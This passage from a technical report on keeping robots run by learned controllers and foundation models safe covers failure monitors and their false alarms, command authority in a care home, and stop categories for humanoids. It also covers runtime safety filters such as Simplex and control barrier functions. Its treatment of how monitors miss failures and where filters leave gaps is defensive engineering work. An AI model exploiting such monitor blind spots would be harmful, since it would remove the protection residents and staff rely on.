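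Their monitor therefore learns from successful and failed attempts. It breaks the network's activity down into separate features and names some of them, such as "gripper near the bowl". If the feature for closing the gripper becomes active before that one, the monitor can identify the error as closing the gripper too early. Such an explanation could help a nurse decide how to respond to an alarm. In simulated tests of three robot models, the named features detected failures as well as the network's full activity did, and on one model they gave half as many false alarms.

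Such monitors can miss many failures or notice them late. *MOON* (2026) tested agents that follow directions through simulated buildings, and on one benchmark 43.7% of failures never set off an alarm. The alarms that did sound came a median of 13 small steps after the agent went off course.

An unauthorised order can pass all these checks, because the network, the joints and the scene may all be normal. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) similarly notes in *Physical AI Safety* that a safe action can still be unauthorised. The robot has to check the source of a command separately, for example with a coded badge or a digital signature from a staff tablet. The signature proves which tablet sent the order but not who was holding it. Detecting a robot that works against a stop also requires a separate circuit that measures whether the motors respond within a set time after someone presses the stop button.

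### False alarms

Suppose a robot really loses control once per million operating hours. Its detector catches every such case but also gives a false alarm once per 10,000 hours. These rates are invented, but they show the problem. In a million hours there will be:

- 1 real alarm
- 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 false alarms

Only 1 alarm in 101, or about 1%, is real. Real losses of control are so rare that even a decent detector's occasional false alarms far outnumber them. A company with 1,000 of these robots, each working 16 hours a day, gets 1.6 false alarms a day and a real one about every two months.

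A care home with five of the robots gets a false alarm about every four months and a real one about every 34 years, so most of its staff will only ever experience false alarms. Each time, a robot stops in a corridor with somebody's lunch, and a nurse has to leave a resident to deal with it. After a few of these, asking the maker for a less sensitive detector seems reasonable. The change will also seem to work, because interruptions become rarer at once, while the first real loss of control that the detector misses may be decades away.

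If the maker raises the alarm threshold, false alarms might fall to a tenth of their previous rate, but the detector might miss half of the real losses of control. The company with 1,000 robots would then get a false alarm about once every six days and miss a real loss of control about once every four months. The people who benefit from fewer interruptions may never hear about a resulting accident in another town.

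Current monitors for learned controllers give far more false alarms than this invented detector. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a pair of monitors that together detected every failure in a set of tests but raised the false-alarm rate to 13%. One version, which used a vision-language model, reported a failure only because the time limit had run out. If the care-home robot ran six errands an hour, a 13% rate would produce about 12 false alarms in a 16-hour day. The comparison is rough, because these monitors detect failed tasks, which are much more common than loss of control.

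The false alarm rate can also rise when a robot moves to a new building. *MOON* set its detector to give false alarms in 10% of successful runs but measured 13%. It had calibrated the detector on new routes through the training buildings, not on buildings the agents had never encountered. A maker that tunes a detector in its own test apartment could have the same problem in a care home.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated how many false alarms are worth tolerating. In simplified form, let p be the share of attempts that fail, S the saving from stopping a failing attempt, and C the cost of interrupting a good one. A detector that catches every failure is worth acting on only if its false-alarm rate stays below

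f* = p / (1 − p) × S / C

If a robot fails one attempt in 21, there are 20 good attempts for every bad one. If stopping a bad attempt does half as much good as interrupting a good one does harm, an ideal detector, which catches every bad attempt, can interrupt up to 1/20 × 1/2, or 2.5%, of the good ones before it does more harm than good. In simulations of robot arms, this limit was between 2.0% and 3.3%.

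False alarms cause lost time and restarts. If a failing robot could break someone's hip, S is much larger, and many more false alarms are worth accepting. But a care-home manager pays for the lost time every month, while the broken hip may never happen. The manager can therefore easily apply the stricter limit to a detector that protects people from injury.

Concern about false alarms has already weakened a safeguard in a self-driving car, which Uber was testing in Arizona in 2018. When the car's software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the human operator took over. The operator got no alert when the delay began. At 44 miles per hour, a car covers about 20 metres in one second. Uber told the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, that it had added the delay because false alarms could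 cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

One of these cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The delay should not get all the blame, because the NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. Still, Uber had weakened the automatic response and relied on the operator as the main protection in an emergency, although she had little to do for most of the drive.

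A better approach is to make false alarms less disruptive. On a weak alarm, the care-home robot could move very slowly and send a message to the staff tablet, and only a strong alarm would stop it. The maker could also require two detectors to agree before the robot stops. This greatly reduces false alarms if the detectors make unrelated mistakes, but it misses any loss of control that only one of them can detect. Kim and colleagues warn that monitors built on foundation models may share mistakes with the models they check, because models from different developers can be trained on some of the same data. Whatever the design, the people whose work the alarms interrupt should not be able to change the alarm threshold on their own.

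### Who may command the robot?

The care-home company owns the robot, the residents live with it, the maker can change its software, and the police may want its help. Their wishes can conflict. The owner may want every resident up by eight, while a resident tells the robot to leave her room. The maker may discover a defect and want to shut down every robot of that model on a night when the home has only two people on duty. A police officer may order the robot to open a door.

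Murphy and Woods proposed that robots respond to people according to their roles, but here the roles conflict. A fixed ranking of roles would be easy to program but give bad results. If the owner always has priority, the robot can enter a bedroom against the wishes of the person in it, while always giving the resident priority lets someone with dementia send it for another resident's medicines.

Dividing authority by the kind of command works better:

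- **Stop:** anyone near the robot, without proof of identity, and the owner or maker from a distance.
- **Keep away from me:** the person concerned.
- **Do a task:** staff, and residents within limits that staff have set.
- **Start again after a stop:** trained staff who can see the robot.
- **Change the limits or the software:** the maker and the owner together.

Arkin's governor similarly required two-key permission to change its laws of war. Under the European Union's regulation, a person remotely supervising an autonomous mobile machine may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see where it is moving, directly or through a camera.

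This division settles the dispute over the bedroom. The robot leaves, and the owner can send a nurse to talk to the resident. The division also lets the maker halt defective robots without waiting for anyone's agreement, although the home then needs enough people to do the robots' work. Remote stopping is also a security risk, because someone who broke into the maker's network could halt thousands of robots at once.

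Police officers are a difficult case because the robot cannot reliably tell a real officer from a burglar who has bought a uniform. It can stop when an officer tells it to, as it would for anyone else, and refer other orders to the manager on duty, who can check the officer's identity and refuse an unlawful request. The police rarely need a tray-carrying robot to open a door, so the delay this adds in an emergency should seldom matter.

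Some conflicts remain, such as when a daughter with legal authority over her mother's care wants the robot to stay until her mother has finished a glass of water, but the mother tells it to go away. Whether the mother can still make that decision is a medical and legal judgement, and the answer may change from week to week. The robot should not make this judgement, but staff can, and they can then give the robot a permission with an expiry date.

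Staff permissions also have to end. A nurse who leaves on Friday should not be able to send the robot on errands on Saturday. If the robot checks every order with a central server, a revoked permission stops working at once, but the robot cannot accept new tasks when the network is down. If it stores permissions for an hour, it can keep accepting tasks for up to an hour without the network, but the former nurse may also keep access for that long.

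Withdrawing a robot's permission halfway through a task can itself create a danger, for instance when the robot is carrying hot soup past a resident. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random points during tests and comparing what the robot does with the exit plan people approved. The maker of the care-home robot could do this with a mannequin in the resident's chair and measure how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors.

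## What should a robot do once control is lost?

A robot that stops as soon as people lose control of it can still cause harm. If it freezes while pouring tea, the pot stays tilted and the tea keeps running. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance how a robot may end each task, as Gill-Lakhowal recommends.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Engineers usually start from IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. It defines three stop categories:

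- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once.
- Category 1 brakes the machine under power and cuts the power when it stands still.
- Category 2 brakes the machine and leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest working parts. Many robot arms have brakes that electricity holds open and springs close when the power goes out. But the stop is rough. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path, according to the *Glossary* Universal Robots wrote for users of its robot arms. These arms make a category 0 stop when they exceed a safety limit or when a fault occurs in the safety-related parts of the control system.

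A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path, but the motors and their electronics must keep working until it stops. Designers can add a timer that cuts the power anyway if the arm takes too long. Category 2 makes restarting quick, but a fault could set the machine moving again. Machines may not use it to shut down when there is danger, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from a maker of industrial sensors. That rule is a problem for a robot that needs power to stay upright.

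| | Cut power at once (0) | Brake, then cut power (1) | Brake and keep power (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm bolted to the floor | Suits serious faults; the arm may swing off its path | Suits most emergencies | Suits pauses between jobs |
| Wheeled base | Works on a level floor if the brakes close without power; a tall load may tip | Suits most emergencies | Suits short waits, such as for a lift |
| Robot that must balance | The robot falls | Works if the robot first reaches a posture it can hold without power | Keeps it standing while its battery, sensors and balance software work |

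### Why a two-legged robot falls

A robot stays standing without power if its joints hold and its centre of mass, the average position of its weight, is above the area its feet enclose. A humanoid often meets neither condition. Knees without brakes fold when the power goes off. Brakes would lock them, but mid-step the centre of mass is often beyond the one foot on the ground, so the locked robot falls over. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report for the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) advise designers to assume that any locked pose is unstable.

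A toppling robot leaves people little time to react. If h is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, a small lean θ₀ grows roughly as

θ(t) = θ₀ × cosh(t / √(h/g))

For a robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up, the time constant of a fall, √(h/g), is about 0.3 seconds, so a lean of one degree grows to about ten degrees in 0.9 seconds. A nurse who notices the tilt has time to do little more than step back.

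If the 80 kg care-home robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 630 joules (80 × 9.8 × 0.8). That is nearly 16 times the kinetic energy removed by stopping the robot at walking pace, so cutting the power to prevent a gentle bump could break someone's leg.

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, written by the technology chief of a company that sells robot safety systems, also argues that a category 0 stop can make things worse when a humanoid is walking. It proposes that robots slow down, change route or pause before resorting to a full stop. That is sensible, but part of the proposal relies on constant wireless contact between the robot and its surroundings, which the robot would not have after losing its link.

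Four-legged robots are less likely to fall when their power is cut, but they still can. The emergency button on the RBQ, a four-legged robot made by Rainbow Robotics, cuts the power to all its motors, and the robot's legs do not lock by themselves. The company warns users that the robot can then slide, roll or fall on slopes, stairs and slippery floors.

### How makers respond

Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoid robots, found that its own safety equipment could make its robot, Digit, fall. An early version of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but its *Built for the Real World* recounts that Digit would fall if it lost communication with the controller. Agility later put a safety computer inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled stop before cutting the power. The company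 still keeps its deployed robots behind barriers, but says its next model will work near people, at a safe distance, without barriers.

In a controlled stop, Agility's robot Digit might put down its load and get onto all fours before switching off, the company's technology chief told MIT Technology Review. It would have a fixed time to reach a safe state. This approach works well when the robot loses its connection or someone comes too close, because its legs still work. A robot with a failed knee motor may be unable to kneel. Digit has also fallen when no one had told it to stop. At one trade fair, it seemed to be moving boxes normally when it collapsed face down on the concrete and dropped its container.

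If a knee fails, Neura's humanoid is meant to try to recover its balance and, if it can't, to collapse onto itself like an imploding building, its founder said in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. This should protect bystanders, because a 1.6-metre robot that topples stiffly could land anywhere in a circle of about 8 square metres, while one that folds up within half a metre of its feet could land only within about 0.8. Collapsing this way offers less protection to a person who is right beside the robot or lying on the floor after a fall. Prather and Keller put the average humanoid at 66 kg and warn that a slumping one could trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly person. The founder was describing a design goal, and the news report includes no test results.

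Other makers avoid legs. Dexmate, an American company, puts the battery and electronics of its long-armed robot into a wheeled base, and one of its founders told the Wall Street Journal that it "will not fall". Keeping the weight low helps because the robot tips forward when it decelerates faster than g × d / h, where g is gravitational acceleration, d is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels, and h is the height of the centre of mass. If d is 0.3 metres, lowering the centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.3 metres raises the limit from 3.3 to 9.8 metres per second squared, so the robot can brake about three times as hard. It still cannot climb stairs.

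### What ISO 25785-1 is meant to settle

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a safety standard for robots that can fall over when they lose power. Mint reported in mid-2026 that ISO expects to publish it by mid-2028. Carole Franklin of A3, an American automation trade association, had given a similar date in February, according to ZDNet Korea. The project won approval in May 2025 and has a 36-month schedule, which she called fast for a standard. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part, and by mid-2026 a committee was reviewing a draft.

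ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* does not have to define a humanoid, because it applies to any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels. According to BSI, the British standards body, the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these machines, and the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around.

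A central problem for the new standard is which movements a robot may make to stop. Prather and Keller point out that most safety standards forbid a stop from introducing new hazards. But a humanoid may have to take another step or throw out an arm to keep its balance. Forbidding such movements would make falls more likely, while allowing all of them would let the robot hit a bystander to stay upright.

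The experts also need a way to test balance. Engineers normally rate a protective function by its dangerous failures per hour, but a humanoid whose parts all work can still fall if the floor is wet or somebody bumps into it. Prather and Keller therefore favour measuring how often the robot succeeds in particular conditions. A maker might have to show, for example, how often its robot reaches a stable posture after a push of a given strength.

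Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who chairs the ISO group, told MIT Technology Review that the group wants to standardise the goal and let designers choose how to reach it. The standard will therefore probably allow both Digit's crouch and Neura's collapse. The care home will need other guidance, though, because the standard covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access.

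### What drones do when the link fails

Drone makers have had to solve a similar problem, because a drone with rotors also falls when its motors stop. Many consumer drones record their take-off point by satellite navigation. If the radio link fails for more than a few seconds, the drone climbs to a preset height, flies back in a straight line and lands.

Returning home works only if the drone can determine its position, nothing tall stands in the way, the battery lasts and home is still a good place to land. A drone that took off from a boat may return to open water because the boat has moved. Operators can instead set the drone to land immediately, which avoids the flight back but could bring it down on a road or a crowd.

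Some larger drones can also end the flight deliberately. A separate system stops the motors and may release a parachute, so that the drone comes down before it reaches a town or an airport. This sacrifices the drone on the assumption that the ground below is emptier than the ground ahead, but a robot in a care home has no such empty area around it.

A fallback can also fail because it shares software with the system it backs up. In August 2010, a US Navy robotic helicopter lost its link to its operators during a test flight in Maryland and entered restricted airspace near Washington, The New York Times reported that month. A software fault prevented it from following its programmed procedure for a lost link. Operators later regained control, and nobody was hurt.

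### When driverless cars pull over or wait

A driverless car that cannot continue its trip tries to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. It may brake in its lane, or pull over so that other traffic does not run into it. Pulling over is usually better on a busy road, if the car can detect what is around and underneath it.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 miles per hour, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles. She survived with serious injuries. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

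Cruise explained the error in a recall notice to the US road safety regulator in November 2023. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, so it tried to move the car out of traffic instead of keeping it still. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that one of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view the whole time, but the software did not keep track of her. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

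The fallback relied on the car's assessment of the crash when that assessment was least reliable. A better rule would keep the car still after any impact unless separate evidence showed that nobody was underneath. More cars would then block traffic after minor bumps, but that is usually less harmful than dragging a person.

Standing still can cause trouble too. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and driverless cars operated by Waymo stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo explained in a blog post a few days later that its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such lights that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and the power cut led to so many requests at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer.

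Asking for help works when only a few cars need it at a time. During the power cut, many cars had the same problem at once, and the staff who normally answered quickly could not keep up. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

A maker of care-home robots could have this problem too. Suppose it employs ten people who each need three minutes to help a robot, so they can answer 200 calls an hour. If a network failure makes 1,000 robots call at the same time, the last one waits five hours. Each robot therefore needs a safe state that it can hold without an answer, and the staff in the building need a way to move it.

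### Choosing a safe state in the care home

The care-home robot cannot respond the same way in every situation. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of hot water, which a robot may pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand. The safe way to stop also depends on what the robot is holding and where it stands. The robot should choose how to stop using simple measurements, such as the load on its hands and the angle of its feet, rather than its learned controller, which may be the part that has failed.

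Suppose a robot is carrying soup at one metre per second when people lose control of it. Stopping within 5 centimetres would require braking at about 10 metres per second squared, which would tilt the surface of the soup by about 45 degrees. Stopping over 50 centimetres would tilt it by only about 6 degrees, ignoring sloshing. The robot should therefore brake gently unless someone is within that half metre, in which case a spill may be better than a collision. A lid would let the robot brake hard with much less risk of a spill.

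After braking, the robot should stand still, keep its balance and hold the tray level. If only the link has failed, it can put the tray on a clear table away from residents and then crouch. If its learned controller has been misjudging the scene, it should wait for staff, since it might mistake a resident's lap for a table. If a knee is failing, the robot may have less than a second, which is too short to put the tray down. The lid then has to prevent the burn, and the hand should keep its grip without power.

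The robot should respond differently when it is supporting a person. Its jobs don't include lifting people, but an unsteady resident may grab its arm. If the robot crouches or switches off, the resident could fall with it. A steady pull on the arm should therefore make the robot stand firm and call a nurse, even if its usual time limit for switching off has passed.

If control is lost while a robot is helping someone stand up, the robot should bring the person back to a seat, or complete the movement if that is quicker. Prather and Keller cite a standard for assisted-living robots, IEC 63310, which advises that robots that help people move by means other than wheels or wearable devices should be able to finish their tasks. If someone presses the stop button, the robot should stop lifting but keep holding the person's weight. Staff also need a mechanical release, because locked arms could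 trap the resident. Until makers can show that a two-legged robot stays up when a joint fails, a care home should leave this work to a hoist or a robot with a wide, heavy base.

Stairs are the worst place for the robot to lose control. It cannot easily get onto all fours there, and if it collapses, all 80 kg of it could fall down the steps, whereas on a flat floor it would stay within half a metre. If the link drops and the way is clear, the robot should continue to the nearest landing. If a joint fails, it should hold the handrail and sit down on the steps. If someone presses the stop button, it should keep its balance without taking another step, because someone's hand or foot may be underneath it.

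The robot also should not stay on the stairs for long, since it could block residents and staff during a fire. Several people might have to carry it away, and the home may have only two on duty at night. A home with a lift should keep the robot off the stairs, and could then buy a wheeled robot.

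## How can limits on motion be enforced on a controller that cannot be fully checked?

A rule such as "brake gently unless someone is within half a metre" protects residents only if the robot's learned controller cannot break it, and nobody can prove this for a large neural network. Engineers therefore put a much simpler component between the network and the motors, where Arkin also put his ethical governor. This component uses distances, speeds and forces, and changes or replaces any command that would take the robot past a limit.

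### A simple controller behind a capable one

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the best-known arrangement of this kind in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". According to Crenshaw (2008), who wrote her doctoral thesis under Sha, it combines two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sorting a list is a simple example. A fast, complicated program sorts the list, and a short program checks the result. If the check finds a mistake, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the list again. The list always ends up in order, even if the fast program is full of errors.

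A robot cannot take back a collision, so its check has to come before the mistake. Sha's design, the Simplex architecture, works like this:

1. A capable but unproven controller, such as a foundation model, proposes a command.
2. A runtime monitor, a separate program that watches the controller while it works, predicts where the command would take the robot.
3. The monitor works out whether a simple, proven controller could still keep the robot safe from there.
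4. If it could, the command goes to the motors. If not, a switch gives the motors to the simple controller.
5. Once the robot is safe and stable again, the switch can return control to the capable controller.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines two terms that the third step relies on. A state is admissible if it breaks no limit, and recoverable if the simple controller, starting from that state, can keep the robot within the limits indefinitely.

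Suppose a wheeled robot rolls towards a closed door at 1.0 m/s, and its simple controller only brakes, at 2 m/s². The robot needs 1.0² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 metres to stop. Ten centimetres from the door, its state is still admissible because it has not touched anything, but it will hit the door whichever controller is driving the motors. The monitor therefore has to switch to the simple controller at least 27 centimetres from the door, which is the 25 centimetres needed to stop plus the 2 centimetres the robot travels between checks at 50 checks per second.

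Some fighter aircraft have a similar safeguard against pilot error. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, a system called Auto GCAS takes over and performs a fixed manoeuvre, a roll and then a pull upwards, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

The hard part is working out which states are recoverable. On a wet floor the robot might brake at only 1 m/s² and need half a metre to stop. If the designer assumes a dry floor, the robot will hit doors when the floor is wet, but assuming a wet floor makes it brake much too early the rest of the time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that the switching can only be as good as the description of the recoverable states. The remedy in its title is to build that description while the machine is running, to suit current conditions.

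Two-legged robots lack a simple backup controller that anyone has proved safe, because even stopping takes complicated balancing software. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace proving the backup controller safe in advance. A humanoid's monitor might simulate the next step followed by a complete stop, and allow the step only if the simulated robot stays upright. Mehmood and colleagues proved that their version was safe and used it to prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft flown by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. A humanoid's monitor would depend on an accurate simulation, and a foot on a loose rug is difficult to simulate.

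The original Simplex design covered only mistakes by the complex controller, but the monitor and the simple controller also have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the example of an operating system fault that crashes one of them and leaves the machine unprotected. A robot maker can reduce this risk by putting the safety software on its own computer, with its own watchdog timer.

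### Keeping a distance from people

A door stays where it is, but a person may keep walking towards the robot while it brakes. ISO first set out the usual rule for this in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The distance between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot must never fall below

D = w × (T + v/b) + v × T + v²/(2b) + C + Z

where w is the person's walking speed, v is the robot's speed towards them, T is the robot's reaction time and b is how hard it brakes. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

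Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the standard assumption when a robot does not measure people's speed, and a robot moving at 1.0 m/s that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s². It needs 1.0 / 2 = 0.5 seconds to stop after it reacts. The terms are then:

- The person walks 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.96 metres.
- The robot covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it starts to brake.
- The robot covers 1.0² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 metres while braking.

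The total is 1.31 metres, before the allowances for reach and sensor error. Nearly three quarters of it comes from the person's own movement. A distance of 0.35 metres would be enough only if everyone stayed still, and someone standing still can start walking at any moment. The standard assumption about a person's speed can also be too low. If a visitor's child ran at 3 m/s, the same robot would need 2.15 metres.

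Published distances vary greatly with the robot and are worth checking. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 metres for a small arm moving at 0.5 m/s. For a larger arm at 5 m/s, *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 0.236 metres, excluding error in locating the person and the allowance for reach. That calculation assumes the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and 0.05 metres. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s to a stop in 0.1 seconds travels 0.25 metres, which would raise the total to 0.44 metres.

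A robot can also use the rule in reverse. It measures the current distance D and solves for the highest speed it may have:

v_max = √(w² + (bT)² + 2b(D − C − Z)) − bT − w

Without the allowances, the robot in the example may move towards a person at up to 1.0 m/s when it is 1.31 metres away, 0.61 m/s at 0.8 metres and 0.34 m/s at 0.5 metres. At 0.16 metres it must stand still. Such a robot could hold out a glass of water for a resident to take but could not bring it to their lips.

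For jobs that involve contact, the specification offers a different limit, on the force and energy of a collision. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how engineers turn it into a speed. They treat the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring with stiffness k, which can take a force of at most F. The robot's speed must then stay below

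v_max = F / √(mk), where 1/m = 1/m_robot + 1/m_person

The two masses are effective masses, the amounts that take part in the collision. As an invented example, suppose F is 100 newtons, the spring takes 25 newtons to compress by a millimetre, and the person's effective mass is 40 kg. If the whole 80 kg care-home robot walks into someone, the speed limit is 0.12 m/s. If only an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg hits them, the limit is 0.30 m/s, which is one reason to build light arms.

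### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function can limit the direction of a robot's movement as well as its speed, which is often better than only slowing the robot down. If a vase stands between the robot's hand and a cup, braking would protect the vase, but moving the hand slightly to the left would also let it reach the cup.

The engineer first chooses a formula, h, that measures the safety margin. It is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The robot may then use only commands that satisfy

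rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The margin h may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. At h = 0 it may not shrink at all, so a robot that starts safe and obeys the condition at every moment stays safe. The number α sets how quickly the margin may shrink.

A safety filter applies this condition to every command from the learned controller. If the command u₀ already satisfies it, the filter passes it on. Otherwise the filter looks for the permitted command u that makes

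|u − u₀|²

as small as possible, which means the least change that restores safety. A computer can solve this small problem many times a second. In *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which presents a filter of this type for robots run by foundation models, the phrase for the approach is "minimally invasive".

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from people and α is 1 per second. If d is its distance from a person, the margin is h = d − 0.5 m. At d = 1.0 m, the margin is 0.5 m, so the distance may shrink at no more than αh = 0.5 m/s.

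If the person is standing still, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 m/s. When the learned controller commands 0.8 m/s towards the person and 0.3 m/s to the side, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. At 0.75 metres from the person, the robot may approach at only 0.25 m/s, and in theory it keeps getting closer to the half-metre line without reaching it.

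If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the distance shrinks faster than the permitted 0.5 m/s even when the robot stands still. The robot has to retreat at 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 m/s at least. If there is a wall behind it, no permitted command exists. Stepping aside does not satisfy the condition either, because a sideways movement barely changes the distance at first.

The method doesn't specify what the robot should do in this situation, so designers have to decide. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that lets the original command through when it finds no permitted one, and records the event. This is acceptable in an experiment but a bad choice near people, because the robot carries out the learned controller's command exactly when it has run out of safe options. The care-home robot should stand still, which a Simplex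 design with a simple stopping controller would make it do. The person may still bump into it, but the robot adds no speed of its own to the collision.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof behind a barrier function applies only to the robot and obstacles as the formula describes them. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that its filter keeps a robot's hand from hitting an obstacle, provided that the software picks out the right obstacle and computes a shape that encloses all of it, so the proof does not cover an obstacle that the cameras miss.

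Correct measurements can also arrive too late. If a system updates its map of obstacles 40 times a second, a person walking at 1.6 m/s moves 4 centimetres in the 25 milliseconds between updates. A larger margin accounts for this movement if the engineer knows the longest possible delay and the highest speed of anything nearby.

The model of the robot's own motion also has to be right. Hu and colleagues assume the hand reaches any commanded speed instantly, but a real robot takes time to slow down, and α determines how hard it must brake. A robot that approaches as fast as the condition allows has a speed of v = α × h, and must slow down at a rate of α × v to keep obeying the condition. With α at 1 per second, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s needs to brake at only 0.5 m/s². Hu and colleagues and Agarwal both set α to 10, which at 1.0 m/s would require braking at 10 m/s², five times what the robot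 in the separation example can manage. Their setting may suit a small arm moving slowly over a table, but on the care-home robot the filter would act too late. That robot should use an α of 2 or less, or a formula for h that subtracts the braking distance.

Finally, somebody has to express the danger as a distance, a speed or a force. As Kim and colleagues note, a physical safety filter cannot infer that handing over a knife is dangerous. Some researchers therefore train a network to estimate the safety margin. In a test for *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot arm handled a bag that could spill, a danger that is hard to write as a formula. Without a filter, the robot always lifted the bag and spilled it. With a filter that switched to a backup, the robot lifted the bag the least but could hardly move it along the table, which makes a barrier function that corrects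 commands gradually attractive. But a learned margin comes from a network that nobody can fully check, so the mathematical proof now provides little assurance about real bags.

Danger in a conversation is even harder to measure. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) add a monitor to models used for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils at school. They do not claim an absolute formal guarantee, because the monitor often cannot identify the situation with certainty and social norms are hard to turn into measurable limits.

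### Filters around foundation models

Since late 2025, several groups have put barrier functions around vision-language-action models, including π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence. Hu and colleagues say their filter, AEGIS, was the first. It works in stages:

1. A vision-language model looks at the scene and the instruction and names the one obstacle that the arm is most likely to hit, such as a red milk carton.
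2. A second network finds that object in the camera image, and a depth camera supplies points on its surface.
3. The software wraps the points in the smallest ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains them.
4. At every step, the filter makes the least change to the model's command that keeps this ellipsoid apart from another one around the robot's hand.

The last stage takes about 0.36 milliseconds, a small fraction of the time the model needs to produce its commands. Hu and colleagues tested the filter on SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 simulated tabletop scenes with everyday objects in the way, and ran each scene 50 times.

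Later filters cover more of the robot. Agarwal's uses five ellipsoids to protect against collisions with the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tracks one moving object. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole arm, anything it is holding, and every obstacle that the sensors detect. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a real arm can still do its job with a filter like AEGIS. Each pair of figures in the table compares π0.5 without and with the filter.

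| Experiment | Runs in each condition | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1,600, simulated | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Agarwal | 3,744, simulated | 34.4% → 72.7% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 1,600, simulated | 23.1% → 91.2% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, ordinary training | 40, real arm | 0% → 100% | 37.5% → 5% |

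The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the groups used different scenes and counted collisions differently. Agarwal counted a collision in any run where the object moved more than a millimetre. Wilkinson and colleagues left out contacts that the simulator reported while the visible shapes were still apart. When they reran AEGIS under their rules, it avoided collisions in 73.0% of runs and completed 68.1% of the tasks. Their own filter caused a third as many collisions but finished fewer tasks. The share of runs that were both safe and successful was similar, at 54.4% for AEGIS and 52.1% for their filter. Their filter is the better choice near people because it causes fewer collisions.

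A filter can also help a robot finish its task. Hu and colleagues saw robot arms without a filter knock over objects, which then hid the object the robot was meant to pick up.

Many of the remaining collisions come from parts that a filter does not cover. Wilkinson and colleagues found that the share of collision-free runs fell from 91.2% to 76.7% when their filter ignored the object in the robot's hand. Better sensing would remove only some of the rest. In one of Agarwal's tests, an object moved 30 centimetres away during the task, and the filtered arm disturbed it in 22.4% of runs. With perfect knowledge of the object's shape and movement, the arm still disturbed it in 18.4% of runs. Agarwal's filter leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded and only approximates how the other parts of the arm will move.

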